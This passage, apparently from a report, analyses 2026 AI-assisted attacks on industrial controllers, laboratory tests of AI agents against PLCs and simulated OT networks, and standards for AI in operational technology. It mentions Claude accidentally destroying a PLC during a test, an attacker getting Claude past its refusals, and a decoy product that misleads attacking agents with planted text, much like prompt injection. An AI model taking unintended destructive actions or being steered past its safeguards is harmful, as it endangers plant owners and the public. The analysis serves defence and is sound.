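The US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, FBI, Department of Energy (DOE) and EPA gave stronger evidence that attackers use AI in a warning on August 19. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), also known as AA26-231A, says that attackers are using AI to write scripts that target Siemens S7 controllers in the US. The scripts combine public information about the controllers with an existing open-source library. They can read and change a controller's memory and program, and they are disguised as ordinary monitoring tools.

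The most targeted sectors are manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial facilities. The targeted models include Siemens' safety controllers, which do the same kind of job as the controllers the Triton group targeted at Petro Rabigh.

The activity the agencies describe is mostly preparation, although they call it "an active threat". Attackers look for exposed controllers, test scripts on them, and read and write data in their memory. The agencies think the attackers are probably learning about their targets to disrupt them later. They list safety incidents and damaged equipment in the advisory only as possible outcomes. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, a summary from George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes reconnaissance and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks.

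The advisory names no attacker or victim, and its technical section doesn't explain how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts. The agencies may well have good evidence they can't publish. In Monterrey, by contrast, investigators could read the attacker's exchanges with the model.

The attackers may not have needed AI. According to Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*, Siemens said that the advisory "does not describe new vulnerabilities" and that the attackers were exploiting possible misconfigurations or insecure operation. The open-source library already handles communication with the controller, so a competent programmer could have written a similar tool without AI. The agencies argue that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time required, but give no figures.

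Brian Proctor, who runs the OT security-testing company Frenos, agrees with them. He said that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time" (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). He called the reported activity the first half of an operation to cause physical effects, and said the second half takes little effort once the first is done. That seems right if the aim is to stop a controller or lock out its owner. Damaging a particular plant takes more knowledge of its process, as in the Triton case, but an attacker might gain some of that knowledge by reading a controller's memory over a long period, which is a good reason to take reconnaissance seriously.

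An attacker's script that only reads data can be hard to distinguish from a legitimate monitoring tool. The advisory therefore recommends looking for unusual behaviour, such as connections from computers that engineers don't use for programming, or changes without a matching work order.

### Supermarket freezers in France

On October 11, attackers remotely started the defrost function of refrigerators in French supermarkets, spoiling fresh food. An early count included about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 from Coopérative U (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*). France's finance minister later put the total at about 700 of the country's 10,000 supermarkets (James, 2026, *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit*). The security company Sekoia reports in *The Cold Chain on Fire* that store directors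 expected losses that could reach tens of millions of euros.

Many of the stores used controllers from the Danish company Danfoss. Danfoss confirmed that most affected units were either old models that no longer received updates or newer ones with outdated software, as Poireault (2026) reports in *France*. The company had fixed three flaws in the newer model in 2025. Attackers plausibly exploited unpatched flaws, but Danfoss hadn't confirmed how they got in. The attackers also reached equipment from other brands, so Danfoss's flaws can't explain every case.

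At a store near Bordeaux, the attackers reportedly changed a freezer's setpoint from −22 to 150°C. No freezer can heat food to 150°C. The effect of such a setpoint is that the controller always finds the air cold enough and never starts the compressor. Suppose that the freezer stands in a shop at 20°C and, once cooling stops, loses 5% of the remaining temperature difference every hour. After two hours the air inside is at

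20 − 42 × 0.95² = −18°C,

and after eight hours it is at about −8°C. An alarm in the first hour or two would probably save the food, while staff who discover the problem in the morning may be too late. An active defrost adds heat and leaves less time.

A fixed limit on the setpoint, like the range that restricted the cooling controller BCOOLER, would have rejected 150°C. It wouldn't necessarily have stopped the defrost, a normal function that freezers need.

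A technician near Bordeaux saw several settings change every second. Poireault (2026), in *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*, reasonably takes this as a sign of automation, but any simple program can change settings that fast. Amir Preminger of the security company Claroty told Poireault that he didn't think the attack was sophisticated, although the damage was clearly intentional. So far there is no published evidence that the attackers used AI, and no obvious step for which they would have needed it.

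Connecting their freezers helps the supermarkets meet European rules, which require timed temperature records and an alarm for abnormal warming. It also allows remote repairs. But a link that only transmits readings could probably satisfy the rules without letting anyone send commands to the freezers.

### The second wave and the blood service

France's government response team told owners on October 12 to disconnect the controllers from the internet or restrict access to them, according to IntelFusions' *France warns of mass hacks of Danfoss store controllers* (2026). Censys counted 1,825 exposed Danfoss control panels in France on October 11 and 537 on October 14, a fall of 71%. Patched and unpatched versions disappeared at about the same rate, so owners were disconnecting the panels rather than updating them. Outside France, the number fell only 17%, from 1,166 to 966, as Poireault reports.

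A second wave of attacks hit about a dozen European countries on the night of November 1. These countries may have been hit partly because they hadn't disconnected their controllers from the internet, but investigators haven't shown how attackers entered each site, and some victims were exposed through a contractor.

One of these was France's national blood service, where attackers changed cold-room settings at three sites, including units normally kept at about −30°C, which they set to 110°C. The service's monitoring and alarm systems caught the changes, and staff regained control of the equipment or moved the products elsewhere. The service reported no losses of blood products (Martin, 2026, *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration*).

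The alarms worked against an attacker who changed the settings but not the temperature readings. Claroty had shown that an attacker could switch off a Danfoss controller's cooling while the controller kept reporting normal temperatures. A cold room needs an alarm with its own thermometer to detect that kind of attack.

### The FBI warning of December 5

On December 5, the FBI warned that attackers had been using autonomous AI tools against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure organisations since at least October. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the tools automate every step from the first scan to data theft. The FBI's example is ARTEX, a tool whose name can appear in the traffic it sends.

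The evidence of AI use is stronger here than in the supermarket attacks, because the FBI has identified a particular tool and published technical signs of it. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), CISA had also said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. But an attack on a critical infrastructure organisation can expose customer data without affecting equipment such as pumps, and neither account mentions an attack on an industrial controller. The FBI also named no victims.

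People could carry out each of these steps without AI, but they would struggle to do so at the same speed against many targets at once. In that sense, a large automated campaign may well need AI.

### An active threat but not a new one

There is no published evidence that AI was used in the 2026 attacks that did physical harm, and the warnings about AI don't report any such harm. One likely reason is that exposed controllers are so easy to attack that AI adds little. Another is that AI use is hard for victims to detect. A PLC's log, if it has one, may record a changed password but not who or what wrote the script. The lack of evidence therefore doesn't rule out AI in the water or supermarket attacks.

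Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took a calmer tone than the US agencies. In November it reported a marked rise in attacks that use automated tools and AI models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It described these attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. In OODA Loop's *FBI says even in an AI-powered world, security basics still matter*, FBI official Jason Bilnoski similarly said that attacks follow the same steps as before, but at "an incredible speed".

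These views are compatible, because "active" means that attackers are at work now, and they can be using a familiar method. The US agencies go further in calling AI-written scripts an "evolution" in what attackers can do, but their argument is also about time and expertise. Laboratory tests on Danfoss and WAGO devices give more direct evidence of what AI can do with such equipment.

The British assessment covers cyberattacks in general, and its reassuring part applies least to small water utilities. Good practice prevents nearly all of these attacks, but only where people follow it, and thousands of controllers are still on the open internet after years of warnings. Their owners have partly relied on attackers not bothering with them, which becomes riskier as attacks take less effort.

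### Disconnection and manual operation

The water notice's first recommendation is to take controllers off the internet, and the French figures show that many owners can do this within three days. It works against attackers whether or not they use AI.

If Plymouth disconnected its two towers and 14 pumping stations from the internet, somebody would have to drive round to check them. At 20 minutes a site, one round would take more than five hours, while the tank with the stuck sensor overflows in 25 minutes. The FBI and EPA therefore suggest ways to keep monitoring the sites remotely, such as a private mobile network or a secure gateway that checks every connection.

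The notice also tells utilities to practise manual operation. Staff who can start a pump by hand can keep the water flowing while engineers recover the controllers. The engineers need to check that a backup doesn't contain the attackers' changes before restoring it. The notice recommends keeping a PLC's key switch in the "run" position, but switching to "run" after an intrusion locks in whatever program the attackers left.

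Following the FBI's December advice to automatically contain intrusions takes more care in a plant than in an office. Disconnecting a pumping station from the outside is usually safe, but if the PLC loses contact with a sensor it reads over the network, that could cause the overflow the defenders were trying to prevent.

Many owners may not know that their controllers are connected to the internet. The Siemens advisory warns that contractors with remote access can leave a controller exposed without the owner realising, and recommends that owners pass its advice on to them. Forescout recommends checking a contractor's setup at every customer's site. After an attack on one town, checking the contractor's other sites could protect other towns sooner than waiting for each utility to find its own modems.

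## Laboratory tests of AI agents against industrial equipment

Investigators can rarely tell whether real attackers used AI, but in a laboratory, researchers can choose the model, record what it does and see where it needs help. Between summer 2025 and October 2026, several groups ran laboratory tests of AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results. Success rates ranged from about 5% to 100%, mostly because the tasks differed widely. Some agents only had to write a plan or solve puzzles, while others had to take over a real device or cross a whole network.

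### The cost of taking over one controller

In September 2026, Forescout published a test of whether AI could adapt an attack program from one PLC to another. The two PLCs, both from the German company WAGO, share a flaw that became public in 2021. They differ internally, so a program that exploits the flaw on one doesn't work on the other. Forescout had a working program for the first PLC from earlier research. It gave Claude that program, the second PLC's internal software, and the PLC itself to practise on.

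Claude needed a lot of help. In one session, it misread the software and produced an attack that didn't work. In a later session, it crashed the PLC, which confirmed the flaw but didn't give Claude control. Getting control took much longer, and Claude spent much of that time on false leads. The researchers then switched to a stronger model, showed it which part of the software mattered and told it to ask for help when it was unsure. Once Claude could run a harmless test program on the PLC, it needed only 12 minutes to write two more, which made the PLC send simple network messages.

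This final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees. Those figures leave out the earlier stages and the researcher's pay. If the researcher cost $100 an hour and supervised throughout, the total would be

536 + 8.5 × 100 = $1,386,

which would pay for almost 14 hours of the same researcher working alone. AI would have saved money only if the researcher needed longer than that without it. Forescout accepts that the researcher could have done the job faster and more cheaply alone, without destroying the PLC.

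In a follow-up session, the researchers asked Claude to extend the attack so that they could control the PLC remotely. One attempt wrote to the PLC's permanent memory and destroyed the device, which nobody had intended. The OECD lists the test in its database of AI incidents as *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), but classes it as a hazard rather than an incident because it caused no harm outside the laboratory.

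Claroty's test in October was far cheaper. *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026) describes how Claude reproduced three known flaws in a Danfoss refrigeration controller in about 28 minutes, for about $6. Claude started with the controller's software, some analysis tools and public records that identify the flaws and their type. It reproduced two flaws by itself but confidently took a wrong approach to the third. After a researcher redirected it and supplied a better tool, it reproduced that one too, then combined two of the flaws to take full control of a laboratory device.

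Claroty had discovered these flaws itself, so its researchers were well placed to recognise a wrong answer. An attacker without that knowledge might have followed the same false lead for much longer.

The WAGO attack cost about 90 times as much as the Danfoss one, largely because the flaws were of different types. On the Danfoss refrigeration controller, Claude had to get past a login and pass commands to the operating system, much like an attack on ordinary office software. The WAGO attack required precise control of a closed device's memory, without the tools that programmers normally use to see what went wrong. Both tests began with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was good enough only for the Danfoss attack.

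Forescout argues that AI could make it cheaper to attack many related devices at once. At the WAGO price, adapting the program to 20 more device models would cost about $10,700 in fees, which a government could easily afford. But it would also take 170 hours of an expert's attention, at 8.5 hours per device model, and such experts are scarce. The economics will change mainly when AI models need less help, so the amount of steering in such tests matters more than the price.

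The Danfoss result already matters for owners who are slow to install updates. If an attacker can turn a public notice of a flaw into a working attack in half an hour, an owner who needs three weeks to arrange an outage to install the update is exposed for nearly all of that time. But attackers often don't need a software flaw, as the July attacks on American water controllers suggest.

Claroty and Forescout sell OT security products, so they benefit when owners worry about such attacks. Forescout's account is still quite persuasive because it reports so many failures.

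### Attack plans and competition puzzles

Brian Proctor's company, Frenos, tested whether AI models could plan an attack on an industrial system. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos gave ten models information about potential targets and asked them to work out the steps towards specific objectives. Of the nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 asked for a complete attack plan.

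| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Three best models | About 90% |
| Three other models that Frenos considered frontier | 17.9–31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, did much worse than the top three models, but the best of them beat three models that Frenos considered to be at the frontier. Frenos didn't name any of the models, so outsiders can't easily find out why.

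Refusals might explain part of the difference. The American consulting and technology company Booz Allen (2026) keeps an index of how well models attack a test network, and found that every US frontier provider it tested restricts such use. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack when Booz Allen lacked special authorisation. A study that counts refusals as failures will make a capable model look weak, even though an attacker may get around the refusals, as the Monterrey intruder did with Claude.

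Repeated attempts would also narrow the gap. If each plan from the best foreign open-weight model has a 36.2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.638⁵ = 89%,

about the same as a single attempt by one of the best models. For the best US open-weight model, five attempts would give only 23%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misunderstands a target will probably misunderstand it again. The attacker also needs some way to recognise the good plan, and trying out the bad ones on a live plant could attract attention.

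Today's open-weight models won't stay behind for long either. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested, was 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyberattack tasks. The gap was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025. In Booz Allen's October update, the best Chinese score for carrying out an attack had risen from 47 to 70, while the best American score was 86. The Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, can run on a user's own computer, where no provider can screen requests or ban an account.

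Frenos' tests produced attack plans but did not carry them out. At Monterrey, Claude's idea of getting into the control systems through the gateway was reasonable, but its password guesses failed. A plan that looks complete can also fail at the first detail where the real target differs from the information the plan was based on. But Frenos used a fairly simple set-up, and its technology chief, Harry Thomas, told reporters that a better one could have improved the results. Frenos also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells an AI-based platform for simulated attacks on OT, according to CIO Influence.

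A contest run by Dragos in October 2025 allows a direct comparison between an AI agent and people. More than 1,000 teams had 48 hours to solve 34 industrial security puzzles based on material such as network recordings and suspicious programs. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, report that their agent, CAI, solved 32. It briefly led after about seven hours and finished sixth, although its developers stopped it halfway through the contest. The top three teams each solved 33.

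The paper reports that CAI collected its first 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the five best human teams, but one slow starter pulls that average down. CAI took 5.42 hours, about ten minutes less than the fastest team of human specialists, which took 5.59 hours.

People fetched the puzzles for CAI, submitted its answers and gave it occasional hints, and it used every official hint that the contest offered. Some puzzles were easy despite their industrial setting. In one worth 400 points, the answer was in the file as readable text, and a simple search found it.

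Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that a contest puzzle has a known solution and no adversary who reacts. Much of the work was also defensive, such as reconstructing what an intruder had done, and none of it involved controlling a plant. Their company, Alias Robotics, develops CAI and also reports that CAI found a way to change the settings of a manufacturer's heat pumps remotely. The paper describes that work as free of human intervention in one place and as "semi-autonomous" in another.

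### Crossing a simulated network

An attack on a plant usually has to pass through several computers before it reaches a controller. AISI tests whether AI agents can do this in two simulated networks, which it calls ranges. One imitates a company's office network, and the other, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology (OT).

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had failed to complete Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its ability to attack OT. GPT-5.5 also got stuck in the IT part, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

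AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower a month later, in three of ten attempts. No model had done so before. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. On the office network, the new version succeeded in six of ten attempts, compared with three for the old one.

These results are more than six months old, and today's best models would probably do better on Cooling Tower. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyberattack tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which is about a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both later exceeded that trend.

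Both ranges are easier than a well-defended network. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and it loses nothing by setting off alerts. The office range has 32 steps. Suppose that each step had a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stopped the attack. The chance of getting through all 32 unnoticed would be

0.95³² = 19%,

and a success rate of 60% would fall to about 12%. An agent that knew about the defenders might act more cautiously, of course. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Axios that agents can already explore a network without necessarily triggering alerts. AISI says it is adding active defences to its tests.

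*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios during Booz Allen's October test of operational technology (OT) in an isolated laboratory. The models worked through unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one case, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes.

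The 16 minutes began after the network's perimeter had been compromised, so they don't include the time an outsider would need to get that far. The agents had to adapt to some obstacles, but a fixed obstacle is different from an engineer who notices the intrusion and disconnects a cable. The 16 minutes would matter much more if the network was closely monitored than if nobody was defending it. If each scenario was one independent attempt, eight successes out of eight would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%.

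Real attacks on OT have taken far longer. Palo Alto Networks' *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* puts the average time between an attacker's first activity and an effect on OT at 185 days. The Triton group was inside Petro Rabigh's networks for at least three months. Those periods can include time attackers spent waiting, hiding or studying the plant, and they end with an effect on equipment, whereas Booz Allen's 16 minutes end on arrival at the control network. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much faster AI is, but the laboratory result suggests that defenders can't count on months of warning.

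Booz Allen promotes a product called Vellox Labs Guile as a defence against AI-powered attacks. According to ExecutiveBiz, it plants signals in a network that lead an attacker's agent towards decoys and away from real systems. The idea is plausible because agents act on what they read, and it resembles prompt injection used in defence. Booz Allen also wants the authorities to set deadlines by which operators must show they are ready for attacks with AI. The company's commercial interest is a good reason to want an independent group to repeat its results, though that interest doesn't make them wrong.

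Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran an earlier experiment for defensive purposes in summer 2025. It used Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate attacks on a model of a water treatment plant that combined computers with a physical process. Defenders use such exercises to find what their monitoring misses, and repeat them after making changes. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* says the work took three hours instead of "multiple weeks".

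Claude took three hours to reconstruct an attack, which is easier than inventing one, and the researchers had built some of the necessary tools in advance. The laboratory estimated the "multiple weeks" rather than timing people doing the same job. If people would have taken two 40-hour weeks, Claude was about 27 times faster. That speed could help a defender who can currently run only one exercise a year. When one of the prepared tools failed, Claude found another known technique that worked, much as Booz Allen's agents adapted a year later.

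### Moving equipment and causing a planned effect

An attacker who can reach a controller and move a valve may still be far from causing the damage they want. How close the AI agents came to causing such damage varied widely between tests.

| Test | What the AI had at the start | Effect on equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Frenos (Sabin) | Information about the target | None |
| CAI (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues) | Files and hints | None |
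| Claroty (Zaltzman) | Public records of the flaws and the controller's software | Full control of a laboratory device |
| Forescout | A similar attack program and the PLC itself | Control of a PLC, then its accidental destruction |
| Cooling Tower (AISI) | Access to the network | Completed attack in a simulation |
| Pacific Northwest (Anthropic) | Prepared attack tools | Attacks on a model of a plant |
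| Booz Allen (Townsend) | A compromised perimeter | Real equipment moved in a laboratory |

Take the 10-square-metre water tank, and suppose that an agent can take control of the inlet valve in 90% of attempts. To flood the floor, it must open the valve, not close it, and keep it open for 25 minutes before an operator steps in. The separate float switch must also fail. If an agent that knows nothing about the tank has a one in two chance of choosing the right direction and a one in three chance of going unnoticed, and the switch fails one time in 100, the chance of a flood is

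0.9 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/100 = 0.0015,

or about one in 670. These numbers are invented, but they show why a 90% success rate at moving equipment can't stand in for the probability of damage. An agent that understood the tank perfectly might always choose the right direction and avoid notice, which would raise the chance to 0.9%. The float switch would still prevent 99% of the floods, because the agent can't reach it over the network. Without the switch, the same agent would succeed 90% of the time.

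How much an attacker needs to know depends on the equipment. The people who attacked French supermarkets needed little knowledge once they could change the settings, because almost anyone can guess what happens to food when a freezer stops cooling. Destroying the refrigeration machinery takes more knowledge. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder at an Israeli food producer who forced valves into positions that let liquid carbon dioxide flood the compressors. The compressors were beyond repair, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

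The case comes from the security company Kaspersky's review of about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary phishing, backdoors or ransomware. The few that reached machinery differed mainly in whether the attacker understood it well enough to break it.

Forescout's researchers had earlier used the same flaw as in the WAGO test to work out a more ambitious attack, which could override the safety system of a movable bridge. This took substantial human expertise and effort, and Forescout concluded at the time that most owners had more urgent problems. It now thinks AI should make them reconsider, though it still says attackers have easier ways to cause many kinds of harm.

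An agent can cause damage by accident without such understanding. If it destroys the tank's PLC while the inlet is open, a valve that springs shut when it loses its signal will stop the water, but one that stays where it is will let the tank overflow. Sabin also notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service. An attacker who doesn't mind what breaks can therefore do harm with much less skill than the Triton group needed.

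Defenders run the same risk when they use agents to look for weaknesses. Forescout sees a more immediate danger in authorised agents taking wrong actions on physical systems than in agents deciding to attack by themselves. Owners would do better to start with a spare controller on a bench, as Forescout did, than with the one that runs the pumps.

AI may also eventually give attackers the knowledge of the process that they lack. In the simulated acetone plant, language-model agents with access to the plant's data often found an action that kept it running after a fault. An attacker with the same data might use a model to find an action that shuts it down. A proper test of this danger would have to give an agent an unfamiliar process and a specific effect to cause, and include working float switches, relief valves and operators who respond to alarms.

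## Government principles and safety standards for AI in operational technology

On December 3, 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the NSA and Australia's cyber security centre, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. This voluntary guidance for owners who want to use AI in their plants covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. The international safety and security standards are older and far more exact, but engineers wrote them for programs whose behaviour is specified in advance.

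### Four principles and ten risks

Under the four principles, owners should understand AI, including its particular risks and how developers build it securely. They should consider whether AI suits the job, since an established method may do it with less trouble. They should set up governance by deciding who is responsible for the AI, how staff test it and which rules apply. They should also build in oversight and failsafes, so that people notice when the AI goes wrong and the plant can run without it. In its summary, NSA (2025) advises owners to use AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

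The agencies list ten kinds of risk. One is drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as conditions in the plant move away from those in its training data. In the BCOOLER trials, this change happened when the chillers got dirty. Another risk is that staff can't tell why a model chose an action, so they take longer to find a fault, and auditors may have nothing to check. An attacker may manipulate a model or its data to bypass safety measures. Operators who rely on AI may miss problems it fails to detect and forget how to run the equipment by hand.

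Training data creates a less obvious risk. Owners often collect a plant's measurements in one place to train a model, and an intruder who steals them can plan a more precise attack. Such data would probably have helped the Triton group.

Much of the joint guidance is sensible but general. But it also makes a practical recommendation, to train operators to check the AI against other evidence, such as a second sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. The agencies also write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", the part of safety that depends on control equipment working correctly. An owner therefore can't hand that responsibility to a model.

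The guidance works through only one business case, an easy one in which a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. The only risk listed is replacing equipment too early. The guidance gives no comparable example of AI used for control.

### Language models and safety decisions

In the table of risks, under reliability, the agencies conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". This is their firmest statement on language models. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false data.

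The phrase "almost certainly" allows for an exception, though the agencies don't describe one. Safety here means physical safety, so a language model may still help schedule maintenance or answer questions about a manual. The agencies expect language models to work mainly in the business network, possibly on data exported from the plant.

It is less clear whether "such as" also covers a neural network like BCOOLER's, which reads sensors and outputs numbers. The remark about reliability applies to AI in general, so a cautious owner would apply the advice to these networks too. A language model that advises a human decision-maker is harder to classify, because an operator who always follows its recommendations has in effect let the model decide.

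### An AI that adjusts the chlorine dose

Suppose a small waterworks treats 600 litres of water a minute and wants to use an AI model to adjust its chlorine dose. Some of the chlorine reacts with matter in the water, and the rest, called the residual, keeps the water safe in the pipes. Too little chlorine leaves microbes alive, and too much can harm people who drink the water. Every five minutes, the model would read the flow, temperature, cloudiness and residual and choose a new dose. A PLC would then drive the dosing pump.

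The agencies' definition of safety includes systems that deliver chemical agents, so the proposal is clearly within scope. "Require" and "forbid" are too strong for voluntary advice, but a utility that followed it would reach roughly these answers:

| Question | Advice in the joint guidance | Result for the dosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the job need AI? | Consider established methods first | Compare it with a fixed rule that doses in proportion to flow |
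| Can it be a language model? | Almost certainly not, for safety decisions | Use a numerical model |
| Where should it run? | Send data out of OT, with no lasting access back in | Easy for an adviser, difficult for a controller |
| May it act alone? | Limit active control without a person in the loop | Some human approval, but the amount is open |
| How should testing start? | On test equipment, then realistic equipment, then in production | No first trial on drinking water |
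| What happens when it fails? | Return to ordinary automation or manual control | Keep the fixed rule ready, and practise using it |
| How accurate must it be? | Set thresholds, but no figure given | The utility has to choose |

The advice on data flow suits a model that only makes recommendations. The plant sends its measurements out, the model processes them elsewhere, and an operator enters the new dose. A model that sets the dose itself has to send commands back into the plant. The utility could avoid a permanent outside connection by running the model on a computer inside the plant's network, but someone would then have to maintain that computer.

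Human approval is also hard to do well, because a model that sets a new dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and no operator will examine them all carefully. The agencies suggest using safety thresholds or alternative sensors to determine when a person steps in. The utility could let the model set doses within 10% of what the fixed rule would choose, and have an operator approve any larger difference. The right limit depends on the water, so the guidance can't specify it.

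A limit on the pump's speed would not be enough. A dose of 2 milligrams per litre takes

2 × 600 = 1,200 milligrams of chlorine a minute.

If the flow falls to 100 litres a minute and the pump stays at the same speed, the dose rises to 12 milligrams per litre. The limit therefore has to apply to the chlorine per litre, calculated from a flow meter whose readings the AI can't overwrite, and the pump has to stop when the water stops flowing.

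The failsafe needs some thought too. Closing the inlet is a safe response when a tank is about to overflow, but stopping a chlorine pump sends untreated water to customers unless something stops the water as well. If the 10-square-metre tank stores treated water 2 metres deep and customers draw 0.4 cubic metres a minute, it lasts

(10 × 2) ÷ 0.4 = 50 minutes.

Staff would have to get the fixed dosing rule working within that time, which is a good reason to practise.

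### What the zero-trust guide adds

CISA's April 2026 guide to zero trust in OT makes several of these answers more specific, although it doesn't mention AI. Under zero trust, no user or device gets access just because it is on the network, and defenders assume that an intruder has already got in. For the dosing AI, that means planning for the possibility that an intruder controls it.

The most useful addition is separate permissions for each data tag, a single named value in a controller. The utility could let the AI write the dose setpoint but only read the residual, the alarm limits and the maximum dose. An intruder who took over the AI could then choose a bad dose within the permitted range but couldn't widen the range. Many older controllers can't enforce such permissions, so a gateway in front of them would have to.

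For data leaving the plant, CISA describes data diodes, whose hardware lets information pass in only one direction. The supplier of the dosing model would get access only during agreed maintenance periods. Staff would keep an emergency account to use during an overdose.

The zero-trust guide also calls for a formal review of every change, covering engineering, safety, operation and maintenance, and a full backup before and after the change. Retraining a model can change how the plant behaves, so it should count as a change. No small utility could hold such a review every day, which rules out the daily retraining that BCOOLER used.

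This conflicts somewhat with the joint guidance, in which the agencies recommend continuously updating models with new plant data. An owner can satisfy both by collecting data continuously but installing a new model only after a review, perhaps twice a year. The model will then not reflect recent changes in the plant, so operators need to watch for drift between updates.

### Why a learned model has no full specification

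IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety and the source of the SIL grades. It separates random hardware failures, whose frequency engineers can estimate, from systematic failures, which have a definite cause and recur until someone changes the design or how people use it. Software faults are systematic, so the standard relies heavily on how people develop software. Developers write down what a safety function must do, then check the design and the program against that specification.

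That works well for a hand-written rule. "If the residual stays above 3 milligrams per litre for one minute, stop the pump and the water" is a complete instruction, and a reviewer can test the program just below and just above the limit. Nobody can write a similar instruction for the best dose in every kind of water, which is the main reason for using a learned model. The training data replace the specification, but they contain only recorded or simulated cases.

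Testing every case isn't possible either. If the model reads ten measurements, and each can take 100 values, there are

100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ combinations.

At a billion tests a second, they would take more than 3,000 years.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) lists the "non-existence of an a priori specification" among the problems of checking AI systems. Mature safety standards don't cover AI, and some forbid it. According to the technical report, checking is less difficult where a known scientific relationship connects a model's inputs to its outputs, because engineers can then compare the model with the science. Chlorine dosing falls in between, because chemists understand how chlorine reacts but the utility may not know what a storm has washed into the river.

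ISO/IEC warns that repeated training can give common cases too much weight and make a model miss rare but critical ones, so more data doesn't always help. For example, a dosing model could improve on ordinary days but get worse at handling a storm.

The report covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in control of equipment that an ordinary safety function protects, and as an aid in designing safety functions. The second is by far the easiest for the waterworks, because only the fixed limit on the dose then needs a SIL, and engineers can specify that limit fully. The Simplex architecture uses the same idea.

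IEC 61508 also has an order of preference for reducing risk. Designing out the hazard comes first, protective devices second and information for users last. A dosing pump too small to deliver a harmful dose at normal flow would be an example of designing out the hazard, and an intruder can't increase the pump's capacity over the network.

### Standards that are still in draft

TR 5469 sets no requirements, so ISO and IEC are writing a successor that will, TS 22440. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, Germany's standards body, the requirements will cover the same three uses of AI, and engineers will apply them alongside existing safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing standards don't fully address AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI hard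 for industries to adopt.

The comment period on a committee draft of the third part of TS 22440, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026. Belliardi (2026) reported in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* that all three parts were still in progress in late May. Reynolds & Moore (2026), a company with a voting member in the drafting group, was still presenting a draft on June 30 and warned that it might change. A supplier that advertises a dosing model as built to TS 22440 is therefore probably referring to a draft.

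IEC 62443 is the main series of security standards. It has separate parts for plant owners, service providers, whole systems and individual components. In the personal view of Belliardi, secretary of the IEC committee responsible for industrial control, AI products still have to meet it. Many parts of the series are under revision.

Belliardi gives several reasons why AI fits these standards badly. Engineers can patch one faulty component of an ordinary program, but correcting a learned model may mean retraining all of it. AI agents can change roles, which makes it hard to decide what each one may access. An incident may be impossible to reproduce, because the same inputs can give different outputs. Most language models have this last problem, since their developers usually build in some randomness, but a numerical dosing model that nobody retrains can always give the same dose for the same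 inputs.

Belliardi also thinks security standards for AI are more urgent than safety standards, and further behind. This seems right for the dosing AI. Engineers already know how to build a fixed dose limit, but the limit offers little protection if an intruder can rewrite it.

### Three thousand demands without a failure

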